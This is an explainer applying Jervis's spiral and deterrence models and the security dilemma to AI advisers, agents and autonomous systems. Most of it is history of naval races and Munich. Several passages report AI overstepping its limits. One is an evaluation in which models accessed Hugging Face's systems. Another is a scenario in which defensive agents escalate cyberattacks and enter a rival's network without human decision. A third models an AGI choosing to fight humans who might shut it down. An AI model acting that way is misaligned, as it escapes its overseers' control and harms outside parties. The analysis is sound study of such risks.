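# The Spiral Model and Misread Intentions Between AI Systems

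## The security dilemma and the AI systems that could face one

A security dilemma arises when the steps one party takes to make itself safer make another party less safe. The idea comes from international relations, where it explains how two governments can end up in an arms race or a war when both wanted only to be left alone. AI researchers have begun to apply it to AI systems, which might mistake each other's precautions for threats much as governments have. Some of these systems already advise soldiers or act for companies.

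The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Herz called this a "vicious circle", and it can start even if no group wants to attack or dominate another.

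The historian Herbert Butterfield was working on much the same idea at the time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, which began as a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, he observed that people at war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find that each side was half-right and that a "terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes. Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that Herz thought fear created a structure of conflict between groups, whereas Butterfield thought the fear itself came from a failure of understanding, because people know that their own motives are peaceful and cannot grasp how anyone could find them threatening.

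The difference affects what one should expect of a cure. According to *To Put Oneself into the Other Fellow's Place* (2008), a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders would overcome their mutual suspicion, while Herz believed that adversaries could come to understand each other. Their contemporary Hans Morgenthau doubted that understanding would help much. Jack Merrett's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026) explains that Morgenthau thought people follow their interests and emotions even when they know better. The same disagreement applies to AI systems. Having a different kind of mind might let them escape the dilemma if its cause is the limits of human minds, but would help less if its cause is the situation.

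The British and German navies before the First World War illustrate the security dilemma, though imperfectly. The political scientist Robert Jervis discusses the case in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but the same ships could raid Germany's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, British leaders objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis judges the British position half correct. The German navy was indeed an instrument against Britain, but British leaders often overlooked that their own navy could threaten German trade in any dispute.

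Private citizens can usually protect themselves without threatening others. They can put bars on their windows or move to a safer street, and, as Jervis notes, only criminals need be alarmed. States have fewer such measures available.

A security seeker would leave others alone if it felt safe, while an expansionist wants gains at others' expense even when it is safe. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, calls them insecure and greedy states, and points out that greedy states are simpler to handle because the standard advice is to deter them. Jervis built two models on this distinction. The spiral model describes conflicts in which threats frighten a security seeker, and the deterrence model describes those in which weakness tempts an expansionist.

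### The assurance game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the security seeker's problem precisely. Jervis illustrates the problem with a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters in a group stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter eats a little and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but each will stay only if the others seem likely to stay.

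For two armed parties, catching the stag stands for mutual restraint, and chasing the rabbit stands for building up arms. A game with this order of preferences is called an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The table gives one party's number for each outcome, and the other party's numbers mirror these. The second column shows the prisoner's dilemma, which differs only in the top two rows.

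| Outcome for the party | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 3 |
| It builds alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a security seeker in the assurance game puts the chance that the other will restrain at p. Its expected payoffs are:

- if it restrains: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- if it builds: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is at least as good as building when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. If the other party has a 70% chance of holding back, restraint is worth 2.8 and building 2.7. At 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and building 2.6, so the party builds. A party can therefore have good reason to build even if it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back.

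The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing course alone. Both sides show restraint in one and build in the other. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

Only the order of the four payoffs comes from Jervis; the numbers are illustrative, and changing them changes the threshold. The worse it is to be caught unarmed, the higher the threshold. Raising the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold to one half. Reducing that payoff to −6, as for a party that a surprise attack would destroy, raises the threshold to eight ninths. Jervis makes the same point by comparing Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions plain. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by then, so it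 reacted to small disturbances, including revolutions inside other countries. The two governments could have behaved quite differently even if they had held identical opinions of their neighbours.

The chance p depends on how likely the rival is to be a security seeker and how likely a security seeker is to show restraint. An expansionist will build in any case, while a security seeker may build out of fear. If an observer is 80% sure that its rival is a security seeker, and thinks a security seeker in the rival's position would show restraint 80% of the time, the chance of restraint is 64%. That is just short of two thirds, so the observer builds. If the rival reasons the same way, both build, although both are harmless and each thinks the other probably is. Voicing the worry can make things worse because, as Jervis notes, a hunter who expresses suspicion gives the others reason to fear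 that he will desert. Restraint is also hard to count on over time, because leaders who are content today cannot bind their successors.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by building while the other holds back. With the numbers in the table, restraint is worth 3p and building is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, which is higher for every p from 0 to 1. Both sides therefore build and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

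Beliefs about the other side's intentions therefore don't affect what a party does in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A party certain that its rival would hold back would still build, to take advantage, whereas in an assurance game the same certainty would end the arms race. Misread intentions can cause a conflict only where a correct reading might have prevented it, so the assurance game is the right starting point. The two games differ less when the same parties meet repeatedly, with no fixed end. Jervis shows that in such a prisoner's dilemma each side may give up the power to exploit the other if the other does the same.

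Which game a party thinks it is in can depend on which outcomes it considers. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson compared British and Russian plans for railways to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no net gain. Nicholson concluded in favour of building. He omitted the case in which neither country built a railway, and Jervis considers the analysis strongly biased as a result.

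Recent papers disagree in a similar way about the race between states to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as the state's own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so whoever pauses alone to work on safety falls behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the technology is so dangerous that both states would rather hold back together than race, which makes the contest a trust dilemma. The two papers differ on whether a state does better by building alone than by joining in mutual restraint. Building alone must come out ahead in the first paper's formula, which includes the two sides' capabilities but no term for losing control of the technology. The paper defends this omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while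 loss of control is a prospective one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the answer depend on the gap between the rivals, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do and the uncertainty of the technology. That approach seems better, since the payoffs should determine which game the states are playing.

### Three kinds of AI party

In all three of those papers, the players are governments and AI is what they build. An AI system can also take part in the game itself, in three different roles.

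The first is a model that advises a government. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) reports that AI already recommends actions to commanders in battle, that Palantir has built military planning tools on language models, and that the US Department of Defense has tested models for such work. An advisory model has no safety of its own to protect. The state faces the security dilemma and officials make the decisions, while the model estimates what the other side wants and how likely it is to hold back. A bad estimate can still lead a cautious government to arm when it would otherwise have shown restraint.

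An agent that acts for an organisation has a larger part, since it may both judge the rival and respond without a person in between. For example, a program that guards a company's network might have permission to probe systems from which it expects an attack. Its aims come from its owner. Some agents that act for organisations already exist, and Hammond and colleagues mention ones that trade assets worth millions of dollars. In early 2025 they called groups of advanced agents "relatively rare", a description that quickly became outdated. They also warn that agents can serve their owners perfectly and still come into conflict, because their owners' interests may conflict. Herz's starting condition fits such agents only partly. Two companies in one country have courts above them, so their agents are more like householders with barred windows than like states. The condition fits better when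 the owners are in rival countries, or when the agents act faster than any court could.

The remaining role is that of an autonomous system that has its own goals and resources and answers to no owner. No such system is known to exist, and research on it is theoretical. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an encounter between human authorities and an AGI, an artificial general intelligence able to do most of what people can. The humans either trust the system or try to shut it down first, and the system either cooperates or fights. The outcome depends on how much the system would gain from confrontation compared with peace. If it would lose by fighting, it prefers to cooperate with humans who trust it, and the result is an assurance game with one peaceful equilibrium and one violent one. If it would gain, trust does not help, and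 the system is expansionist in the sense used for states.

Evidence about advisers and agents comes from systems that people can test, but we can only reason about autonomous systems from the theory and from how simpler systems behave. An AI system's build-up may also not resemble a fleet, since it can consist of computing power, extra running copies or access to other systems.

### What counts as a misreading

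A misreading is an estimate of the rival's motives that the evidence available to the observer at the time does not support, whether or not the estimate later proves correct.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is an expansionist, and then sees the rival build. If expansionists always build and frightened security seekers build half the time, then among 100 such rivals, 20 expansionists and 40 of the 80 security seekers will build. A third of the builders are expansionists, so the observer should raise its estimate from 20% to 33%. If it does so, arms itself, and later learns that the rival was harmless, it was unlucky but did not misread the rival. An observer that jumps to 80% on the same evidence has misread the rival, even if the rival later attacks. An observer can also misread a rival by trusting it too much and explaining away signs that ought to cause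 worry.

A party can arm out of caution without misreading the other. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". A government can follow that advice and still believe, correctly, that the worst is unlikely. If a party must be at least eight ninths (about 89%) confident of the other's restraint before it holds back, it will build at 85% confidence, even though that estimate may be sound. Showing that a party misread the other therefore requires evidence of what it believed, as well as evidence that it armed.

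In economics, *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) draws the distinctions a little differently. It uses "mistrust" for uncertainty about another side's preferences or capabilities, and "misperception" for an imperfect view of its actions. A party may have both problems and still draw the right conclusion from what little it can see, but it misreads the other side when it concludes more than the evidence supports.

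It is hard to establish whether a state misread a rival's intentions, because historians seldom agree on what its government could have known, let alone what it should have concluded. Experiments with AI systems offer a cleaner test, because the experimenter decides what the rival wants and what the system sees, and can compare the system's estimate of the rival's intentions with the one the evidence supports.

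AI systems might misread each other's intentions less often than people do, or more often. Hammond and colleagues think a sufficiently robust AI system could avoid some human errors of judgement, because it can process a great deal of information and attach calibrated probabilities to its conclusions. They also fear that systems without that robustness could escalate a crisis quickly and by accident. The question is whether two AI systems whose only goal is security would, without good evidence, mistake each other's precautions for preparations to attack, and whether they would do so more or less often than people in the same position.

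## The spiral model and the deterrence model

A government can mistake a frightened rival for an aggressive one, or an aggressive rival for a frightened one. The third chapter of Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, with a new edition in 2017) models how each mistake can end in war. Jervis wrote it during the Cold War, when American strategists disagreed about whether threats would restrain the Soviet Union or provoke it.

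### How threats produce a spiral

In the spiral model, both parties are security seekers. Each knows it means no harm and assumes the other knows this too. When one builds up its forces as a precaution, the other feels threatened and protests or builds up its own. Because the first party thinks its forces threaten nobody, it sees no peaceful reason for this reaction and concludes that the other must be planning an attack. It builds up its forces further, and the other reasons about it in the same way.

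A 1949 US Senate hearing on the NATO treaty illustrates this reasoning. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and said that any nation claiming to be its target should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis points out that people who think this way will treat an objection as proof of aggressive intent. The Soviet Union could not have told Acheson that the alliance frightened it without confirming his suspicions.

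According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on Jervis's chapter, a party that makes a threat expects its rival to behave better. When the rival behaves worse, the party decides that the threat was too mild and makes a harsher one. Two sides with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way.

Arming against a peaceful rival can frighten it into becoming more dangerous, and people who overlook this will think that unneeded arms only waste money. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) cites an argument that Richard Perle made in the 1970s as an aide to Senator Henry Jackson. Perle said that the United States should build up its arms whenever it was unsure of Soviet intentions, because it would need the weapons if the Soviets were aggressive and would only have wasted some money if they were not. He left out the possibility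 that the buildup would make a peaceful Soviet Union more dangerous.

### How concessions invite demands

In the deterrence model, a security seeker faces an expansionist. The security seeker believes its rival has a limited grievance, so it makes a concession to settle it. The expansionist knows it wants more. It concludes that its threats produced the concession and that further threats will produce others, so it raises its demands. Eventually the security seeker sees its mistake and threatens to fight, but by then the expansionist no longer believes the security seeker's threats and takes a step that the security seeker will fight over.

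In this model, the security seeker is wrong about what its rival wants, and the expansionist is later wrong about whether the security seeker will fight.

The deterrence model also makes narrower assumptions than deterrence theory in general. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, lists them:

- The rival is highly expansionist.
- The two sides have few interests in common.
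- The rival understands that the defender is content with what it has.
- The rival takes concessions as a sign of weakness.
- Backing down on one issue costs the defender credibility on others.

The advice to stand firm depends on these assumptions. If the rival does not understand that the defender is peaceful, for example, a threat meant to restrain it may frighten it instead.

Game theory helps to explain why the two models lead to opposite advice. Jervis connects deterrence with the game of chicken, in which each side would like to exploit the other but a clash is the worst outcome for both. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a party, pressing a demand while the other gives way is worth 4, giving way is worth 1 and a clash is worth 0. If p is the chance that the other side will hold back, the expected payoffs are:

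- if the party holds back: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- if it presses: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

In chicken, pressing is better when p is above one half. In the assurance game, restraint was better once p reached two thirds. So a government that convinces its rival it will hold back encourages restraint if the rival is a security seeker playing the assurance game, but encourages further demands if the rival is an expansionist playing chicken.

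The two models' recommendations conflict almost completely. In Jervis (1989), *Le débat sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité*, the way to deal with an expansionist is to arm and find allies, while the way out of a spiral is moderation and arms control. Jervis thinks that people who argue for one model or the other mostly disagree about what a particular rival wants, and not necessarily about how security seekers and expansionists behave in general.

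### Britain and Germany before 1914

The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany fits the spiral model fairly well. Germany built its fleet to dissuade Britain from acting against its interests, according to Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer on the two models. Britain saw the fleet as an offensive weapon, built more ships and sought closer ties with France. Germany had spent heavily and now faced a more hostile Britain.

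Geography made matters worse on land because, Jervis argues, Germany could not hold off France and Russia at the same time. Even if Germany had been happy with its borders, it would have needed something like the Schlieffen Plan, under which it would defeat one enemy quickly and then turn to the other. But if Germany could do that, it could also dominate the continent, so France and Russia had to deny it that ability, which made Germany less secure.

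In January 1907 Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office wrote a memorandum on German intentions that argued for firmness rather than conciliation, and his colleague Thomas Sanderson wrote a rebuttal. More than eighty years later, Jervis thought it was still impossible to be sure whether the view that guided British policy had been correct.

Historians also dispute how much Germany wanted the war. Jervis credits Fritz Fischer with showing that Germany's internal politics made conciliation difficult and perhaps unlikely to succeed, which would put Germany closer to the expansionist state in the deterrence model. Glaser replies that to refute the spiral model, one would have to show not only that Germany deliberately provoked the war but also that insecurity was not its reason for wanting to fight. Insecurity may well have been the reason, since Jervis believes that Germany and Austria attacked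 largely because they thought events were moving against them.

Jervis himself doubts that the misjudgements of July 1914 were decisive. He suspects Germany would have gone to war even if it had known Britain would fight. He also thinks Britain could not have let such a powerful and restless country win another European war, whatever Germany's aims. If he is right, the naval race shows how a spiral develops, but not that reading motives better would have kept the peace.

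### Munich

The events that led to war between Britain and Germany in 1939 follow each step of the deterrence model, including the late threat that the expansionist does not believe. At Munich in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, hoping that this would satisfy Hitler. According to Good Authority, the negotiations convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight for its allies. Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, and Britain then promised to defend Poland. Hitler still doubted that summer that Britain would fight. He invaded Poland in September, and Britain declared war.

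Chamberlain's mistake came partly from learning from 1914. Jervis explains that British views about the causes of the First World War disposed people to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have been a good way to avoid an unnecessary conflict if Germany had wanted only to be safe. The case is a warning to anyone persuaded by the spiral model, because a person looking for frightened rivals is more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened rival.

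Jervis thinks firmness from Chamberlain would probably not have prevented the war, though it would have changed its date and perhaps its course. In his view, Hitler would have fought anyway unless Germans had overthrown him, but Britain and France would have done better to fight him earlier, when the balance of forces favoured them. The historian A. J. P. Taylor disagreed, and described Hitler as an opportunist whom Western leaders had misled by giving way. Jervis thinks Taylor is largely wrong, and remarks that Taylor's is almost the only account of Hitler on which threats could have worked.

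### Which conflicts better judgement could prevent

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* sorts spirals by what a government understands when it acts.

Some governments know that their precautions will threaten a neighbour and expect a hostile response, but can find no other way to be safe. Van Evera calls this a tragedy, and it involves no misperception. Others threaten a rival deliberately because they believe states give in to threats, though states more often resist. Van Evera puts Kaiser Wilhelm II and the American general Curtis LeMay in this group. Still others harm a rival's interests without realising it. In 1950, American troops in Korea advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought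 the Chinese understood the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders took this as proof of its unremitting hostility.

Van Evera prefers to reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds, and to call the tragic ones "security dilemma" conflicts. The distinction affects what can be done about them. Governments that understood how states usually respond to threats would make fewer of them, and the United States might have stopped short of the Yalu if it had studied how its advance looked to China. But a government in a tragic conflict already understands these things. It needs a change in its circumstances, such as a way to defend itself without endangering its neighbour, and an AI adviser would not supply that by judging every rival's motives correctly.

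Whether a rival's response surprises a government is one clue to which kind of conflict the government is in. China's intervention surprised Acheson, so he had made a mistake that someone could have corrected. A government that arms and correctly predicts that its neighbour will arm in return has made no such mistake.

Some mistakes also correct themselves faster than others. If a government bullies a neighbour because it thinks the neighbour is cowardly, it knows that it is doing harm, and a firm response shows that it misjudged the neighbour. Van Evera expects a spiral that starts this way to be slower, or not to happen at all. The mistake at the Yalu was harder to notice, because a government that does not know it has threatened anyone will take a firm response as evidence of the other side's bad character.

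### The four situations

Whether a state can protect itself without threatening others depends largely on its weapons and geography. In his 1978 article, Jervis singled out how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending (the offence–defence balance) and whether an observer can tell defensive means from offensive ones (distinguishability).

The balance between offence and defence affects arms races through the cost of answering a build-up. Suppose, for illustration, that one side spends $10 billion on forces that could attack, and the other can cancel the threat for $5 billion. If each later response also costs half as much as the one before, the next two cost $2.5 billion and $1.25 billion, and the whole race costs $20 billion. If it instead takes $1.20 to cancel each dollar, the responses cost $12 billion, $14.4 billion and $17.3 billion, and they keep growing. This is why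 Jervis expects an arms race to settle down when defence is cheaper.

The balance also determines whether striking first gives a state an advantage. When it does, a state that expects war has a reason to start one, even if it would rather have peace. It also has less time to find out whether its fears are justified.

Jervis combined the two factors into a table of four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
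|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look the same** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous situation, security seekers buy the same weapons as expansionists and have the same reasons to strike first, so observers can infer little about a state's aims from its behaviour. Jervis found no case that fitted perfectly, but thought Europe before 1914 came close.

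Most of history has been more like the situation at the top right. Fortifications usually gave defenders the advantage, but the armies and mobile guns that supported them could also attack. Observers could therefore learn little from the kind of weapons a state bought, but they could learn something from the amount. A state that wanted only security could often manage with fewer arms than its likely enemy, and so show that it had no plans for conquest. A large arsenal is harder to interpret, because the state may be aggressive or just very anxious.

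Jervis used the nuclear weapons of the 1970s as his example of forces that look different. Missiles on submarines were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were of little use for finding the other side's submarines, so each superpower could build as many as it wanted without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. A state that wanted to remove that ability would have to invest in anti-submarine weapons, which would give its rival some warning.

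Even then, a misreading could start a spiral. If anti-submarine weapons became very effective, attack would have the advantage, and a cautious state might want them for extra protection. Other states would see the weapons as offensive, but Jervis expects that a state which knew it would never exploit them would tend to assume that they did not worry its rival.

Leaders can be wrong about which situation they are in. Before 1914 they thought that attack had a great advantage, but trenches and machine guns gave the advantage to defence. Jervis argued in 1978 that Europe would have been in the doubly stable situation if its leaders had understood their technology. Germany could have relied on strong defences on both borders, and nobody would have needed to mobilise first. By 1988 he was less confident that this knowledge would have prevented the war, because Germany also believed that its position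 would worsen with time. The leaders' mistake was about weapons, and a government could have made it even while judging its neighbours' motives correctly.

### Rivals that are both greedy and afraid

Jervis's two models classify a rival by whether it is expansionist. Glaser's 1992 article adds a second criterion, whether the rival is insecure. A state can both want its neighbour's land and fear its neighbour, and Glaser considers such states the most important type that the models overlook. The deterrence model leaves them out because it assumes that an expansionist state feels safe.

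The right policy depends on whether a rival is insecure, expansionist, or both. A rival that is only insecure needs reassurance, and the defender's offensive forces will usually make it more dangerous. It may still need deterring, since a frightened state may attack to protect itself. The defender can threaten a rival that is only expansionist without much risk of making it more afraid. A rival that is both is harder to handle, because threats add to its fear and concessions encourage its ambitions.

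Forces that can defend but not attack are attractive in this last case because they make conquest harder without giving the rival a new reason to be afraid. Glaser observes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy, even if a state adopts it on its own. But a state can adopt one only where defensive forces look different from offensive ones and work well enough to rely on. Glaser does not rule out offensive forces, but he argues that a rival is more likely to infer bad intentions from those a state could do without than from those it plainly needs.

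The best response also depends on how the rival sees itself. The MIT notes warn that some aggressors do not know they are aggressors, citing Wilhelm II's Germany as a state that forgot each aggressive act as soon as it was over. A rival that knows it is probing for weakness will understand a firm response, but one that believes itself innocent will see it as unprovoked, so concessions may be safer. Together with Jervis's description of Germany as powerful, restless and paranoid, this suggests that Germany before 1914 may have been both greedy and insecure, which would help to explain why neither model fits it well.

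### Telling the models apart in a crisis

Suppose a government threatens its rival and the rival mobilises its army. The rival might be a frightened security seeker protecting itself, or an expansionist that doesn't believe the threat. If the government initially thought the two equally likely, and expected 90% of expansionists and 80% of frightened security seekers to mobilise, it should now put the chance that the rival is an expansionist at 53%, up from 50%. The mobilisation is therefore weak evidence, although it will probably feel strong to the people who have to respond to it.

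Concessions give ambiguous results too. If a rival remains hostile after a concession, it may have sensed weakness, or the concession may have been too small to calm its fears. Someone who believes in either model can explain a failed policy by saying the government should have taken it further.

The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for nuclear disarmament after the Second World War, shows how a supposed test of intentions can fail. Some of its supporters thought it would satisfy the Soviet Union if Soviet fears were sincere, and that a refusal would reveal a desire for expansion. In retrospect, Jervis does not think they were right. The test would have worked only if a frightened Soviet Union had been sure to accept, but a frightened government may well distrust its rival's plan.

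Asking the rival what it wants does not help much either, although governments have tried it. The United States asked Stalin after the Second World War. Secretly reading the rival's messages would work better, but a rival that suspected this could plant false ones.

Jervis, quoted in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, advised people debating a policy to decide in advance what behaviour by the adversary they would accept as evidence against their own interpretation. A minister who cannot name any such behaviour has no reason to treat the next hostile act as confirmation of that interpretation.

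Hindsight does not always settle the question. Hostility between the United States and Japan rose steadily through the 1930s as each side answered the other's moves, in what looked like a spiral. Jervis thinks the exchange mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, since Japan would risk defeat to dominate China and the United States would fight to prevent it. He also came to argue that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War. In *Introduction*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls being so surprised by this that he asked Jervis whether he believed the security dilemma existed at all, and Jervis replied with questions of his own.

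A correct guess also doesn't prove good judgement. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, correctly concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could and try to overturn the existing order. Vansittart believed he had reached this conclusion because he knew the Germans better than his critics did. Jervis is unsure whether Vansittart had better evidence or reasoning than the officials who disagreed with him.

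Since governments often can't tell which model applies, Jervis recommends policies that won't fail disastrously if they rest on the wrong one. That means combining firmness and a willingness to fight with reassurance and attention to the rival's interests. Glaser notes that this can lead to the same policies a government would use with a rival that is both expansionist and insecure. Jervis admitted in 1988 that neither politicians nor academics had fully worked out how to combine firmness with reassurance.

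### The objection from offensive realism

Offensive realists think this effort to judge motives is a mistake. Their best-known theorist, John Mearsheimer, assumes that no authority stands above the great powers, that all of them have some ability to attack, and that none can ever be certain of another's intentions. He concludes that a rational state that wants to survive should gather as much power as it can and, if possible, dominate its region. On this view, it makes little difference whether a rival is a security seeker or an expansionist, because the two will behave alike and a peaceful rival may have a different government in ten years.

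A government may not need to be certain of its rival's intentions to choose a policy. Suppose that threatening a security seeker does 5 units of harm, conciliating an expansionist does 10, and the right policy does none. If e is the chance that the rival is an expansionist, conciliation is better when 10e is less than 5(1 − e), or when e is below one third. The government only has to judge whether e is above or below one third, and rough evidence may be enough for that.

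An offensive realist can reply that the harm of trusting an expansionist is the loss of the state. If that harm is 1,000 instead of 10, conciliation is better only when e is below about 0.5%, and hardly any rival would fall below that threshold. But threatening a security seeker can also end in a ruinous war. If that war also does 1,000 units of harm, the threshold rises to one half and the evidence about motives matters again. The objection is therefore strongest when trusting an expansionist could destroy a state but threatening a security seeker would only cost it money.

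States also seem to act on their judgements of each other's intentions. Jervis points out that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other increased its arms. If intentions were too uncertain to guide policy, each should have worried about the other's growing strength. Mearsheimer could answer that they felt safer because they had a common enemy, but Britain and France each had to judge Germany more dangerous than the other before they could treat it as a common enemy.

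A state that seeks as much power as possible may also cause other states to unite against it. Defensive realists, who think states need only enough power to be safe, consider this a reason to stop well short of dominance. Mearsheimer thinks such coalitions are less reliable than defensive realists assume, because each threatened state would prefer to let another oppose the stronger state.

His point about future governments is harder to answer. Jervis accepts that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a state will stay peaceful. But inspection can give warning, and a state can limit its losses by cooperating in small steps. A state needs more warning when an attack could succeed quickly, which is why Austria after the Napoleonic Wars could not be as patient as Britain.

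## Why an AI system's build-up is hard to read

Before 1914, British officials knew roughly how many battleships Germany had but disagreed about what they were for. A government watching a rival's AI programme may be unsure of both its size and its purpose. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to.

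Some of the build-up is easy to see. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a project to build superintelligence would need data centres too large to hide from remote surveillance, and that energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would give further clues. But a satellite picture does not show what the computers inside are doing. Size may also become a poorer guide, since Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware.

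### What a rival could observe

Each visible part of an AI build-up has both a protective and a threatening use.

| What a rival might observe | Protective use | Threatening use |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Runs network defences and keeps the owner from falling behind | Trains and runs models that attack |
| Running copies | Watch more of the owner's systems at once | Attack more targets at once |
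| Network access | Gives early warning of an attack | Prepares the way for one |
| Tools for finding software flaws | Let the owner repair its own programs | Let the owner break into the rival's |
| Test results | Tell the owner which safeguards a model needs | Tell the owner which attacks a model could carry out |

Computing power is probably the least informative of these, because companies buy most of it to serve customers. Copies of a model can also change jobs overnight, whereas a navy could not turn its ferries into battleships. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies for its customers and 1,000 to guard its own network. If it moves 5% of the first group to network operations, it has 6,000 copies working there, six times as many as before, with no change to its buildings.

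Test results are ambiguous because a developer has to measure how well a model can hack before choosing safeguards, but rivals can also learn from a high score that the developer has a model that hacks well. The test itself can also do harm. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence agency, described an evaluation in which OpenAI used a benchmark to measure its models' maximum cyber capability. During the evaluation, the models accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work.

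### Software flaws

A software flaw may let an outsider read or change things the owner meant to protect. To repair it, a defender first has to find it and work out what an intruder could do with it, and an attacker needs the same knowledge. Rival states run many of the same operating systems and browsers, so a flaw that one state finds in its own networks is often present in the other's too.

After a state finds a software flaw, it can report the flaw to the software's maker, which protects everyone who installs the repair, including the rival. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, which leaves its own systems exposed. A rival that learns only that the state has a powerful tool for finding flaws cannot tell which it will do.

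Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is such a tool. According to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a summary on an Australian MP's website, the model's ability to find flaws made it too risky for public release. Anthropic first shared it with the American and British governments and around 50 American companies, then with about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Members of this group can use the model to repair their systems before criminals get similar tools. A government outside the group has reason to worry that some members now know how to break into its networks, even if every member uses the model only for repairs.

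### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan describes how network access creates its own security dilemma. A state that watches only its own networks may notice an attack too late. It can learn more by entering the networks of likely attackers to study their tools and plans. But a rival that discovers the intruder sees someone who could steal information now or do damage later.

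The need to prepare early makes intentions even harder to read. An attacker often has to get into a network long before it can do anything useful there, so a state with no plan to attack may still want a foothold in case of war. A rival that finds the intrusion may be unable to tell for months whether it was meant to give early warning or to prepare an attack, and waiting to find out would be risky.

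AI agents could both carry out and discover more of these intrusions. Three researchers at SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, imagine two states that deploy agents for cyber attack and cyber defence. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive attacks gain it more access, while the defending agent might learn that active defence, which can include going after the attacker's own systems, works better than passive defence. The researchers warn that without human oversight, the exchange could become a spiral of escalating cyberattacks. The defending state's agent could then enter another state's network without the defending state ever having decided to do so.

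### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Better tools for finding flaws may help attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe drew this conclusion from simple models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2021). An invented example shows why it could be true. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it independently with equally good tools. Each finds any given flaw with probability x. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100x(1 − x) on average. That is 9 flaws when x is 10%, 25 when x is 50%, 9 when x is 90% and about 1 when x is 99%.

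A head start for the defender also helps. If the defender finds 90% of the flaws while the attacker still finds 50%, the attacker has 5 left to use instead of 25.

This optimistic result depends on the defender fixing the flaws it finds. If it fixes only half of them, the attacker can use 100x(1 − x/2) flaws. This is 37.5 when x is 50% and about 50 when x is 99%, so the attacker keeps gaining as the tools improve. An attacker may also need only one flaw to succeed.

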